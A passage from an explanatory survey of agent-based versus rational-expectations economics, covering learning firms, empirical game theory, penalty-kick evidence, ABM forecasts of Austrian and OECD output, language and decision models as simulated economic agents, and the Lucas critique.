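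| Perfect competition | Makes moderate amounts and charges about the average price | Three or more learning firms that share one table of scores, with shoppers visiting five |

Market power works because shoppers who see only two firms will sometimes buy at any price, and dumping works because the rule-following firms respond slowly. Once several learning firms undercut at the same time, too little is left to gain, so their average profit falls sharply.

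This last result depends on the learning firms sharing a table, which forces them all to follow the same strategy. When each firm had its own table, three firms could all keep dumping profitably. With four firms, some dumped while others charged the market price, and from about 15 firms on, a few also exploited market power. By adopting different strategies, the firms earned more on average than firms with a shared table, although they could not communicate.

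Any number of learning firms raised the economy's total output, which was highest when 7, 10 or 15 of them shared a table. When learning firms used dumping, they drove rule-following firms into bankruptcy and made output more volatile than in the original model, while perfect competition made it less volatile. With a shared table, output was therefore more volatile than in the original model with one or two learning firms and less volatile with three or more. With separate tables, volatility was always higher than with a shared one and declined more gradually as learning firms were added.

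Brusatin and colleagues also simulated a sudden 30% rise in households' willingness to spend. With seven learning firms, the economy met the extra demand sooner and with less inflation than in the original model, especially when the firms shared a table.

These results cover economies in which at most a fifth of the consumer-goods firms learn. The rest never change their rule, even when a competitor's lower prices are driving them into bankruptcy. Real firms would probably notice, and dumping might then no longer be profitable.

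### What "fully rational" means here

Brusatin and colleagues call the learning firms "fully rational" because they maximise a reward, while the others follow fixed rules. But in the game theorist's sense, the learning firms are boundedly rational. They have no beliefs about what particular competitors will do. They see two rounded numbers and treat all the other firms as part of their surroundings. They learn roughly a best reply to the rule-following firms and perhaps to each other.

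The outcome is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. Brusatin and colleagues did not try to compute one, because equilibria are hard to find and their model is far too large. They add that real firms could not observe enough to use an equilibrium solution.

The learning firms also do not describe how real managers learn. Training took 500,000 periods, which is nearly 10,000 years even if a period is only a week, and firms went bankrupt many times during training. Q-learning is better seen here as a method for finding a profitable strategy, which the simulation then uses. Whether any firm could still gain by changing strategy is a separate question, which a method called *empirical game-theoretic analysis* can help answer.

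### Turning a simulation back into a game

The method starts with a simulation and a short list of strategies that agents might use. The modeller runs the simulation for each combination of strategies, records the average payoffs in a table, and then solves the table as an ordinary game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the idea to work around 2000 on bidding and pricing by computer programs. They argue that an ABM alone is too flexible, since for almost any outcome there is some strategy that will produce it. Solving the table narrows the outcomes to those in which agents have no reason to switch to another strategy on the list.

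In their example, three bidders compete in three auctions held one after another. In each auction, a bidder works out what winning would add to the value of what they already have, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount, either 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Bidding a higher fraction wins more often but leaves less profit. There are 27 combinations of fractions, but the bidders are interchangeable, so Wellman and colleagues simulated only ten, 10,000 times each. The table shows a bidder's average payoff.

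| The other two bid | Bidding 0.3 | Bidding 0.5 | Bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 0.7 is always the worst option, so no rational bidder chooses it. With 0.7 ruled out, 0.3 is better than 0.5 in every remaining row, so the only equilibrium is for all three bidders to bid 0.3.

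The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. When the others both bid 0.5, bidding 0.3 earns only 0.1 more than bidding 0.5, which could be chance. If more simulations reversed the difference, all three bidding 0.5 would also be an equilibrium. And 0.3 is the lowest fraction on the list, so a bidder might do better with 0.2. Modellers deal with this second weakness by adding strategies and solving again. Wellman and colleagues tried 0.4, which earns about 50.5 against two bidders at 0.3, so the equilibrium remains.

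The number of strategy combinations grows quickly as a modeller adds strategies. With 100 interchangeable agents, three strategies give 5,151 combinations and ten give about 4 trillion. One remedy is to solve a smaller game in which each of a player's opponents stands for a block of agents. Wellman and colleagues report that a researcher used games of four or six players to study financial markets with up to 216 traders, and that the error was small compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Another remedy is to simulate only some combinations. To confirm that a combination is an equilibrium when no agent randomizes, a modeller needs only its payoffs and the payoffs that result when one agent switches strategy.

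Reinforcement learning can find the new strategies. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), published by DeepMind researchers in 2017, the modeller solves the current table, trains a learner to do as well as possible against that solution, adds the learner's strategy to the table and repeats. If the learner can no longer find an improvement, the solution is probably close to an equilibrium of the full simulation, though a better learner might still improve on it. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses a similar table whose entries are styles of play, each of which may involve a long series of decisions.

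The method could show whether a firm in Brusatin and colleagues' economy that charges the market price would gain by dumping instead. With 20 firms choosing among the three learned strategies and the original rule of thumb, there are 1,771 combinations to simulate. The answer would hold only for those four strategies and for an economy where the other 80 firms never adapt.

### Learning in place of rational expectations

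Researchers have also used reinforcement learning in textbook models of the business cycle and shown that simulated households and firms can learn optimal behaviour. Moll sees reinforcement learning as one possible replacement for rational expectations in models where households differ.

Moll would have households use experience to forecast interest rates and wages directly, instead of forecasting the whole distribution of wealth. They would still choose the best plan given their forecasts, and prices would still balance supply and demand. ABMs usually drop those two assumptions as well, so Moll's approach changes standard theory less than most agent-based modellers would like. It keeps the rich behaviour that comes from having millions of different households.

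Moll argues that any replacement for rational expectations has to be easy to compute, agree with evidence about how people really forecast, and let forecasts change when the economy does. The last requirement comes from the *Lucas critique*, the objection that behavioural rules fitted to past data may change when policy changes. In Brusatin and colleagues' model, when shoppers visit more firms, the rule-following firms keep applying the same rule, but a retrained learning firm switches from very high prices to undercutting.

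Q-learning fits the evidence less well because it takes thousands of years of trial and error. Moll also considers simpler alternatives, such as households that fit a line to past prices and update it as new ones arrive, and calls the case for all of them speculative. Muth's farmers could make a similar forecast by expecting the average of all past prices instead of the latest one. Each new season would then change their forecast less than the one before. Even with d = 0.5 and s = 1.35, the price swings would eventually die out, and the farmers would reach the rational forecast without knowing any of the equations.

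## How the models fare against data

In the laboratory, people can play far from a mixed equilibrium, as Goeree and Holt's row players did when one of their payoffs changed. Professional footballers come much closer to equilibrium when they take penalties.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so a goalkeeper who waits to see where the ball is going dives too late. The kicker and the goalkeeper therefore have to choose a side at the same time. Every kicker has a natural side, which is the goalkeeper's right for a right-footed player. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. The table shows how often the kickers scored, counting the few shots down the middle as shots to the natural side.

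| | Goalkeeper dives to the natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kicker shoots to the other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

If the goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side with probability g, a shot to that side scores 69.9g + 92.9(1 − g) per cent of the time, and a shot to the other side scores 95.0g + 58.3(1 − g) per cent. The two rates are equal when g is 58.0%. The same reasoning for the goalkeeper predicts that kickers choose their natural side 61.5% of the time. In the data, goalkeepers chose that side 57.7% of the time and kickers 60.0%.

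In equilibrium, each player also does equally well on both sides, and nobody can predict a choice from earlier ones. Palacios-Huerta tested this on the 42 players involved in at least 30 penalties each. Success rates differed significantly between the two sides for three of them, and chance alone would produce about two such cases. The players' choices also showed no pattern over time, which is unusual. People who try to behave randomly normally switch too often, as even professional tennis players do when they serve.

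The penalty kick suits equilibrium theory unusually well. Each player has essentially two options, their interests are exactly opposed, and both learn the result at once. Professional players have practised for years, they can watch every penalty on television, and many keep written notes on their opponents. In two-player games of pure conflict, even a rule as simple as fictitious play brings the frequencies of each choice to equilibrium. The footballers' success is therefore good evidence that experience can lead people to an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that they calculate one.

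The tests on single players also have little statistical power. One kicker scored 93% of the time on one side and 69% on the other, but 40 penalties were too few to rule out luck. Palacios-Huerta's combined tests on all 42 players are more sensitive, and did not reject equilibrium either. *Further Field Evidence for Minimax Play*, a 2018 study, also reports equal payoffs and apparently random choices.

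Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, used far more data, covering over three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. They found that pitchers throw too many fastballs, that football teams pass less often than they should, and that both switch between options too regularly. A pitch or a play is only one step in a longer contest, so researchers have to estimate what each choice was worth, and some of the apparent mistakes may come from those estimates. Even so, the penalty result does not necessarily hold for other professionals with as much at stake.

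### Forecasting a whole economy

Modellers who simulate whole economies have mostly checked that their results look realistic, for example by producing booms and slumps or a few very large firms. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) tried the harder test of forecasting Austria's national statistics.

One agent-based model of Austria has an agent for every person and organisation in the country, including about 8.9 million people and 600,000 firms in 62 industries. Shoppers pick firms at random but are more likely to pick cheaper and larger ones. Firms plan their output and prices using forecasts of national output and inflation. All the agents make these forecasts with an AR(1) rule, which predicts a figure from its own previous value, and they re-estimate the rule as new figures arrive.

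Poledna and colleagues set the program to match the Austrian economy in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. From each starting point they ran it 500 times, for up to three years, and averaged the runs. They compared the results with four other models:

- AR(1) on its own.
- A vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of eight economic series from the previous quarter's values of all eight.
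- A vector error correction model (VECM), which also uses long-run relationships between the series.
- A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard type at central banks, in which households and firms optimise with rational expectations.

The table gives the typical percentage error in forecasts of the level of total output (GDP), calculated from the percentage differences that Poledna and colleagues report.

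| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |

The ABM's three-year error was half the VAR's, but the VAR was a weak benchmark. It has to estimate many coefficients from a short history, and beyond the first quarter it did worse than AR(1), which uses a single series. The VECM beat the ABM at every horizon. The ABM roughly tied with AR(1) and with the DSGE model, so on this test a model with rule-following agents forecast GDP about as well as one with optimising agents. None of the ABM's GDP errors differed significantly from those of the VAR or AR(1), since the forecasts cover only one country and one decade.

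Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Poledna and colleagues used final, revised statistics, and the Austrian tables that record what each industry buys from the others come out four or five years late. They also made a set of forecasts using the actual future values of exports, imports and government spending, which a real forecaster would not have. This lowered the ABM's three-year error to about 1.3%.

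An ABM can also forecast single industries, but the results were mixed. For real estate, its three-year error was almost four times that of a VAR. Poledna and colleagues suggest that output in that industry depends largely on how statisticians estimate rents, which no agent in the model decides.

The agent-based model nearly ties with AR(1) because its firms expect roughly the growth that an AR(1) rule predicts and plan their output to match. Poledna and colleagues point out that such expectations can be self-fulfilling as long as firms don't run short of workers, materials or credit. Total output then follows much the same path as an AR(1) forecast. The model's accuracy is therefore evidence that this rule suits Austrian GDP, but very little evidence that real shoppers choose firms, or real firms set prices, as the simulated ones do.

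*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor model for all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each agent stands for 1,000 real ones, and the model adds a housing market. Wiese and colleagues fitted seven parameters for each country to data from before 2013 and made forecasts from 20 starting points between 2013 and 2017.

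With one of Wiese and colleagues' two fitting methods, the successor's median error for GDP was 41% below AR(1)'s after one quarter, 43% below after a year and 62% below after three years. The Austrian model, run for the same countries, was between 3% and 12% worse than AR(1). The successor had lower errors than the Austrian model in 33 of the 38 countries. The paper's introduction extends this count to AR(1) as well, but its results section gives it only for the Austrian model. A statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters favoured the successor in about 65% of cases, a much narrower margin.

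The only benchmarks were an AR(1) model and the earlier ABM. Both had performed worse than the VECM on Austrian GDP, so comparing against a VECM or a DSGE model would have been a more demanding test.

Wiese and colleagues wrote three rules that let firms adjust their expected sales to their own recent growth, and their prices to their own costs and demand. In all 38 countries, the best-fitting version had all three switched off, so each firm raises its price at the forecast national rate, whatever happens to its own costs. Real firms surely do pay attention to their own costs, so the version that forecasts best does not have the most realistic firms.

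Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, tested how little data an ABM needs to forecast growth. The model simulates about 2,000 workers, and its inputs are a table of what 64 industries buy from one another, the size of the workforce and a normal rate of unemployment. New firms open where demand is unmet, and firms close when their wealth falls below zero. Once the simulated economy has settled, it runs for 12 months, and its growth over those months is the forecast for the following year.

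For Austria, the program's growth forecasts for 2011 to 2019 missed by 0.42 percentage points on average in the five years that Jaraiz calls normal, against 0.54 for seven professional institutions. Over all nine years they missed by 1.22 points, against 0.79 for the International Monetary Fund. The nine-year comparison is fairer because a forecaster does not know in advance whether next year will be normal. Always guessing 2% would have missed by 0.54 points in the normal years. Over all nine years it would have missed by about 0.8 points, less than the program did, based on the growth figures that Jaraiz prints beside the institutions' forecasts. For Germany the program's forecasts were too high every year, by 3.68 points on average. Jaraiz attributes the error to exports, because the program assumes that foreign customers keep buying at the level recorded in the table.

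### Language models as simulated people

The simulated people in these economies follow rules that a modeller wrote. Some modellers now replace these rules with a *language model*, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in writing. They describe a situation in words, and the model's answer becomes the agent's decision. Such an agent can react to a new tax, for example, without a rule written for it, but it may not react as people would.

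*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, all released in 2025. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

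A rock-paper-scissors player who follows the equilibrium strategy, choosing each move at random a third of the time, wins a third of the rounds on average against any opponent. But the programs followed predictable patterns. For example, nine times out of ten, some played the move that beats the opponent's previous one, so a player who noticed this could win far more often.

Neither the people nor the language models played the equilibrium. Both did better than chance against the programs with simpler habits. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they spotted the habits sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on. No person or model could beat the program with the most complicated fixed habit.

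To describe how the players differed, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google tool in which a language model writes and improves programs. In the best short program for people, the player counts how often the opponent has used each move, while in the program for the Gemini models, the player counts, for each pair of moves, how often one has followed the other.

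The difference matters against an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors. This opponent plays each move equally often, so the totals don't help predict the next move, but the previous move determines it. People can still learn to beat the cycle because their program also tracks which of their own moves have succeeded after each combination of previous moves.

The program for people predicted the language models' moves poorly, and vice versa. An extended version of EWA, the learning rule economists designed to fit human players, predicted every group less well than AlphaEvolve's programs did. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about behaviour and do not claim that people or language models work this way.

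In one classic laboratory market, people usually bid the price of an asset far above what it will pay out, and then the price crashes. When Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues had language models trade in such a market in 2025, the models mostly kept the price near the asset's true value, and bubbles were small. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a 2026 asset-market study led by Saxena for a similar conclusion. Saxena and colleagues write that the most capable models often become "hyper-rational", which makes them worse substitutes for people.

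A language model is still not a fully rational agent, because nothing guarantees that it makes a best reply or holds correct beliefs about others. It also differs from the boundedly rational agents in a typical ABM. A modeller writes those agents' rules, and so can state a rule or change one part of it to see what happens. A language model's behaviour comes instead from training on human writing and further training to give useful answers, and it can change with the wording of a question or the next version of the model.

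If a market of language models produces a bubble, the modeller has shown that this version with these instructions produces one, but cannot identify the rule responsible. A language model's limits also differ from the ones Simon had in mind. It can follow 300 rounds of play better than most people can, but it gives much the same answer every time.

### Models that return probabilities

This sameness is a serious problem for simulation. Suppose 60% of households would save a windfall and the rest would spend some of it. If a thousand simulated households all save it, each makes the most common choice, but total spending in the simulation is far too low.

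In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues tested a possible remedy by comparing ten decision models with eight language models. A *decision model* is an AI model that reads a description and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Four of the decision models (Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and one from Perplexity) lead on a general test of decision-making. The other six were Luna Decisions, Mercury, Microsoft Decision 1, Clef Omni, AnyJev and Laya. The language models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemma 4, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.5.

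They used three sets of human data:

- A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked households what they would do with 10% more or 10% less income. There were seven possible answers. Each model answered as 1,000 different people, whose age, income, education and other details came from the survey.
- In five laboratory games, players chose a number, such as how much of a sum to give to a stranger or how much to pay into a common fund.
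- In a field experiment, applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and an alternative, such as working from home, at various differences in pay.

The table shows how far each group was from the spread of human answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The units differ between rows. For the games, the figures show how much closer or further the models were than a guess that treats all answers as equally likely.

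| Task | Equal-chance guess | Four leading decision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending survey (divergence in bits) | 0.66 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 0.55 for the best two, 1.22 to 2.47 for the rest |
| Games (percentage points of the answer range) | – | From 2.4 closer to 7.2 further | 8 to 18 further |
| Job choices (dollars an hour) | – | 1.14 to 1.30 | 1.55 to 2.15 |

The leading decision models matched people's answers more closely than the language models did in all three tasks, but in the games they barely beat the equal-chance guess, and Jev did worse than that guess. People's answers in these games vary so widely that a model can come fairly close just by spreading its own answers widely. The game result is therefore weaker evidence than the survey result that decision models reproduce human choices.

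Saxena and colleagues also measured how often a model's answer was more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer. In the games, every language model scored higher on this measure than every leading decision model, and several scored higher than people did. A model can outscore people by always giving the most common answer. If half of all people give one answer and the other half are scattered over many, such a model will be more typical than a random person half the time, while one person will be more typical than another only about a quarter of the time.

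The job choices show the difference most clearly. As the pay gap between the two jobs grew, the share of real applicants who chose to work from home changed gradually. Language models switched from one job to the other almost at once, as if λ in the logit formula were far too high. The leading decision models' predictions changed gradually, as people's choices did. But the gradual change among people probably comes partly from differences in how much they like working from home. A model that returns one set of probabilities for everyone can match this pattern without representing those differences.

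Decision models are also fast and cheap enough for large simulations. Saxena and colleagues estimate that Perplexity's model would simulate 10,000 agents over 50 periods in 4.5 to 13.5 hours for $3 to $9, depending on the simulation. The larger language models would take one to four days and cost $400 to $600.

All the models were trained after the human data had appeared, so the results may have been in some models' training data. Between 25% and 30% of the real job applicants seem to have ignored the pay on offer and chosen at random, an effect that Saxena and colleagues removed before making their comparison. Almost all the models took pay into account nearly every time, so a labour market simulated with them would lack these random choices unless the modeller added them.

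## Why the two traditions have stayed apart

A model with rule-following agents forecast Austrian GDP about as well as one with optimising agents, so forecasting records alone cannot explain why most economists still prefer agents who optimise. Their main worry is that the rules may change when a government changes its policy.

### When policy changes

In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a rule fitted to people's past behaviour may fail under a new policy, because people adopted that behaviour to suit the old one.

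Suppose that unemployment is 5% whenever inflation matches what workers expected. Each point of inflation above that lowers unemployment by half a point, because wages agreed in advance lag behind prices and firms hire more people. For decades inflation varies around 2%, so workers expect 2% and ask for raises to match. An economist who studies the records finds that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment, so a government that wants 3% unemployment raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there. The table shows the resulting unemployment under three assumptions about what workers expect.

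| Year of the new policy | Workers always expect 2% | Workers move their forecast halfway to last year's inflation | Workers have rational expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 4.75% | 5% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% | 5% |

An ABM whose workers follow the rule "ask for 2% more each year" would produce the first column. The rule fits decades of data perfectly, yet the model would wrongly predict that the government can keep unemployment at 3% permanently. Sargent (2008), in a presidential address to the American Economic Association, describes the mistake as giving the government and the public different beliefs. Here the government knows that inflation will be 6%, but its plan works only if workers never find out.

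The problem also arises outside economics. *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021) applies the critique to epidemics. People change their behaviour as infections rise and fall, so a policymaker who treats that behaviour as fixed can choose very costly lockdown rules.

Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, accepts that ABMs with fixed rules may be open to the critique, but argues that some rules do stay the same, including some that regulators impose. One of his models has two traders, a fund that buys shares when they look cheap and a bank that borrows to buy them. The bank follows Basel II, an international banking standard, and borrows more when prices have recently been calm. Its borrowing pushes the price up until the market crashes. With the usual two-year record of past prices, this happens about once a decade, even without bad news from outside. If regulators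 change the standard, the modeller can change the bank's rule to match. Farmer and his colleagues tried this and found alternatives that worked better than Basel II. However, real banks may look for ways round a new standard, which the model leaves out.

Farmer's more general answer is to use agents that learn. The modeller trains them under the old policy, trains them again under the new one, and assumes that people switch from the first behaviour to the second. *ADAGE* (2025), a framework for building such models, also lets the policy adapt to the agents. The middle column of the table shows a very simple learning rule, which ends at the same 5% as rational expectations but also describes the years in between, when unemployment is lower.

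But modellers have to take learning rules from past behaviour too. If the government raises inflation by one point each year, workers who move their forecast halfway to last year's figure end up guessing two points too low every year, so unemployment settles at 4%. Real workers would surely notice that they were always wrong in the same direction. A learning rule therefore answers the Lucas critique only for policy changes that workers using it can learn about.

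Assuming full rationality has a similar weakness. In the last column, workers understand the new policy in its first year, before anyone has lived under it. Sargent remarked in his 1992 lectures, *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, that equilibrium theories work best in situations that people have met many times before. When Eastern Europe gave up central planning in 1989, economists could describe how a market economy would work once everyone had adjusted to it, but they had "virtually no theories about the transition itself". Moll adds that even the best statisticians would have struggled to forecast prices well during the Covid pandemic and the housing boom of the 2000s.

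Sargent also raised a logical difficulty in the same book. Economists often compare the equilibrium under one policy with the equilibrium under another, but if the workers in the example had held rational expectations under the 2% policy, they would already have allowed for the chance that a future government would choose 6%.

The force of the Lucas critique depends partly on the size of the policy change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that people take a long time to notice a modest change. If inflation normally varies by a point or two, workers will be slow to notice its average rising from 2% to 2.25%, and a fixed rule for their behaviour, fitted to past data, should hold up for a while. Fixed rules are least reliable after a large reform, but that is also when it is hardest to believe that everyone forecasts correctly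 from the start. The critique is therefore a strong argument against fixed rules but a much weaker one for full rationality.

### The "wilderness"

Economists often say that a modeller who gives up full rationality enters the "wilderness". They credit the word to Christopher Sims, but Moll points out that Sims (1980) was writing about something else. *Macroeconomics and Reality* refers to the "wilderness of 'disequilibrium economics'", meaning models in which prices adjust too slowly to balance supply and demand. In these models, a firm's hiring depends on how scarce workers are as well as on wages, so anything that affects people's willingness to work could also affect hiring. This makes it hard for an economist to tell which influences to leave out.

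Sargent applied the word to bounded rationality. In a footnote to his 2008 address, he wrote that there are infinitely many ways to be wrong and only one to be correct.

Sims thought rational expectations made it harder to work out causes from data, and he was not defending the assumption. If Americans read about a frost in Brazil, they may stock up on coffee before the price rises, so Brazilian weather can affect American demand as well as supply. Economists had relied on factors like weather affecting only supply or only demand.

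The practical complaint is that each departure from rationality adds free parameters, which are numbers the modeller can choose. Lucas warned economists to "beware of theorists bearing free parameters". QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, an online lecture about Sargent's book, shows why such numbers can also be hard to estimate. In its example, the price in a market equals 5, plus 0.7 times the price that traders expect, plus a random shock. The rational forecast is 16.7. Traders who learn by averaging past prices approach this forecast, but the modeller must choose their initial forecast and how firmly they hold it.

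The traders gradually forget their starting forecast, so later prices contain almost no information about it. In QuantEcon's simulations, the statistical evidence against a wrong starting forecast grew by only 1% when the sample grew from 5,000 prices to 50,000. The evidence against a wrong value for the 0.7, with the 5 already known, grew tenfold.

If traders always give the latest price the same weight, their forecasts never settle, and a statistician can estimate that weight from the data, but only with a lot of it. QuantEcon simulated traders who used a weight of 5% and tested whether a statistician could rule out 8%. The test ruled it out in none of 20 samples with 500 prices, and in 60% of samples with 5,000. Farmer notes that economists have only about 300 quarterly figures since the Second World War, so the record of a national economy is too short to settle even this small question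 about how its members learn.

Other kinds of evidence can help. QuantEcon reports that Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used surveys to show that people rely on the inflation they have lived through when they forecast inflation, and that the young revise their forecasts more than the old. Another study modelled American policymakers who keep re-estimating how the economy works. Requiring the model to match the Federal Reserve's actual forecasts reduced one estimate of how fast policymakers thought the economy was changing by a factor of about 50, and the model could still account for the rise and fall of inflation.

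Farmer proposes fitting each type of household and firm to data on individual households and firms. In the laboratory, researchers know exactly what situation people face and can ask them for their forecasts. But experiments have not produced one rule that works everywhere, since even the fitted number of steps people reason ahead changes greatly from game to game.

Fully rational models have free parameters too. Assuming that people predict the future correctly settles how they form expectations, but a modeller still has to decide what people want and how quickly firms can change their prices. Farmer says that a standard central-bank model has at least 40 or 50 free parameters. One of his students found that the data usually used to estimate them contain only about 500 bytes of information, roughly a short paragraph of text. Many of these models now include "hand-to-mouth" households, which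 spend whatever they earn, because the models don't fit the data well without them.

The objection is even more serious for ABMs, because some of the modelling choices are easy to miss. Few readers noticed that Gode and Sunder's program cancelled all bids after each trade, or that mutations in the Santa Fe stock market tended to fill empty slots.

### Deriving an outcome and growing it

The two traditions also disagree about what counts as an explanation. For most economists, explaining a pattern means deriving it from people's incentives. A theorist can explain why 750 commuters use the bridge by showing that, at 750, nobody can save time by switching.

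Joshua Epstein, the co-author of *Growing Artificial Societies*, holds by contrast that a social scientist has not explained a pattern until someone has grown it, which means making it appear in a simulation of many individuals who follow plausible rules. Growing a pattern is necessary but not sufficient to explain it, because different rules can produce the same pattern. One of Epstein's reasons for requiring a simulation is that an equilibrium may exist but not be reachable in any reasonable time. The hundred friends who all used messaging app B, for example, would practically never have moved to app A by chance.

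Epstein's requirement is too strict if taken literally. Equilibrium theory predicted almost exactly how often goalkeepers dive to a penalty taker's natural side, using only the players' incentives and no simulation of how goalkeepers learn. But explaining why experienced footballers end up near equilibrium, while Goeree and Holt's row players, who played once, were far from it, also requires some account of how people learn.

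According to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), economists distrust simulations because the researcher is "both judge and jury", programming the agents and then watching them do what they were programmed to do. The paper treats Schelling's segregation model as an exception, presumably because few people would guess the result from the households' preferences. Game theorists also choose their players' payoffs, but a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions and can be checked on paper, whereas one run of a simulation covers a single case.

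The disagreement affects how each side explains recessions. Without outside shocks, the standard central-bank model settles down, so its users look for the shock that set off each slump. Farmer compares this to watching a man balance a pole on his hand and blaming every wobble on the wind. The pole wobbles even in a room with no wind, because the man reacts late and corrects too much or too little. The bank and the fund in Farmer's two-trader model produce crashes in the same way. The comparison makes it plausible that slumps can arise within the economy, but it can't show how much outside shocks contributed to any real recession, and both kinds of model can produce realistic slumps.

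### Positions in between

Some economists would give up only part of full rationality. Moll, for example, would replace rational expectations about prices but keep optimisation and the balance of supply and demand. His three criteria for the new forecasts are meant to narrow the many possible ways of modelling bounded rationality.

The first is that the forecasts must be easy to compute. This rules out several popular models of imperfect forecasting, which start from the rational forecast and distort it. In one of them, people expect only a fraction of the change a rational person would expect. If the rational forecast is that interest rates will rise by 2 points and the fraction is one half, people expect a rise of 1 point. But the modeller has to work out the rational forecast before halving it, so the model is as hard to solve as the one it replaces.

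The forecasts must also match evidence about how people forecast. Surveys show that people disagree widely about the future, while under rational expectations everyone with the same information makes the same forecast. Moll thinks economists who already track differences in wealth could also track differences in belief.

Finally, people's forecasts must respond to the economy they live in, which is Moll's answer to the Lucas critique. The forecasts should be roughly right in familiar conditions and may be far off in unfamiliar ones, but even then they must react to a change of policy. A modeller therefore can't test a new policy by copying today's survey answers into a model, since the policy would change those answers.

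Always expecting 2% inflation is easy, but it fails this last test as soon as policy changes. Rational expectations pass it but fail the other two tests in an economy with many different households. Moving the forecast halfway to last year's inflation is easy and adjusts to a single policy change, but not to inflation that rises every year. None of these three approaches is satisfactory, and Moll does not claim to have found one that is.

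His proposal also leaves Simon's original objection partly unanswered. Simple forecasts make each household's problem far easier, but the household still has to find the best plan for years of saving and spending.

Axtell and Farmer see ABM as mainly a complement to conventional economics. They think some problems suit one method and some the other, and that where both apply, the choice should rest on evidence. They list about twenty standard assumptions that ABMs can relax, such as a single price for the whole market or goals that never change. Economists have relaxed most of these before, but usually one or two at a time, because the mathematics soon becomes unmanageable.

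Writing alone, Farmer is less conciliatory. He thinks rational expectations suit noughts and crosses, where children soon find the best strategy, and are useless for chess, where nobody has found one. He expects the two approaches to develop side by side without merging, because one depends on maximisation and the other abandons it.

The evidence is still largely inconclusive. Farmer says it remains an open question whether ABMs of whole economies can forecast better than standard models. His best-known success is a May 2020 forecast that Covid would cut British output by 21.5% in the second quarter; the actual fall was 22.1%. INET Oxford, the research institute where he works, presents this as an achievement of agent-based modelling, but Farmer writes that in a sense the model wasn't agent-based, because nobody in it made decisions. Its accuracy came from tracking which industries would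 run out of which supplies.

### Journals, departments and central banks

The two traditions overlap more in published work than their arguments suggest. Brancaccio, Gallegati and Giammetti (2021), in *Neoclassical influences in agent-based literature*, read the 90 relevant articles among the 100 most-cited economics articles on agent-based models. Of these, 55 (61%) showed the influence of *neoclassical* economics, the mainstream approach in which people maximise their satisfaction and prices reflect scarcity. Some had agents who maximise, and others compared the simulation with a standard equilibrium treated as the ideal.

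Brancaccio and colleagues found mainstream influence in 35 of the 49 articles from 2000 to 2009, but in only 20 of the 41 from the following decade. They suggest that the financial crisis of 2008 drew modellers towards other schools of economics. Articles with mainstream elements also appeared in more widely cited journals, with an average impact factor of 3.35 against 2.21 for the others. That may reflect editors' preferences or subject matter, since many of the articles were about transport or the environment.

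The review depends on its three authors' judgement of what counts as an influence, and their definition is broad. It includes, for example, a simulation of freight deliveries whose customers choose suppliers by maximising utility. One of the three, Mauro Gallegati, is the most prolific author in the literature they reviewed. But when they repeated the search with other keywords, they again found the influence in most articles and a decline in the second decade.

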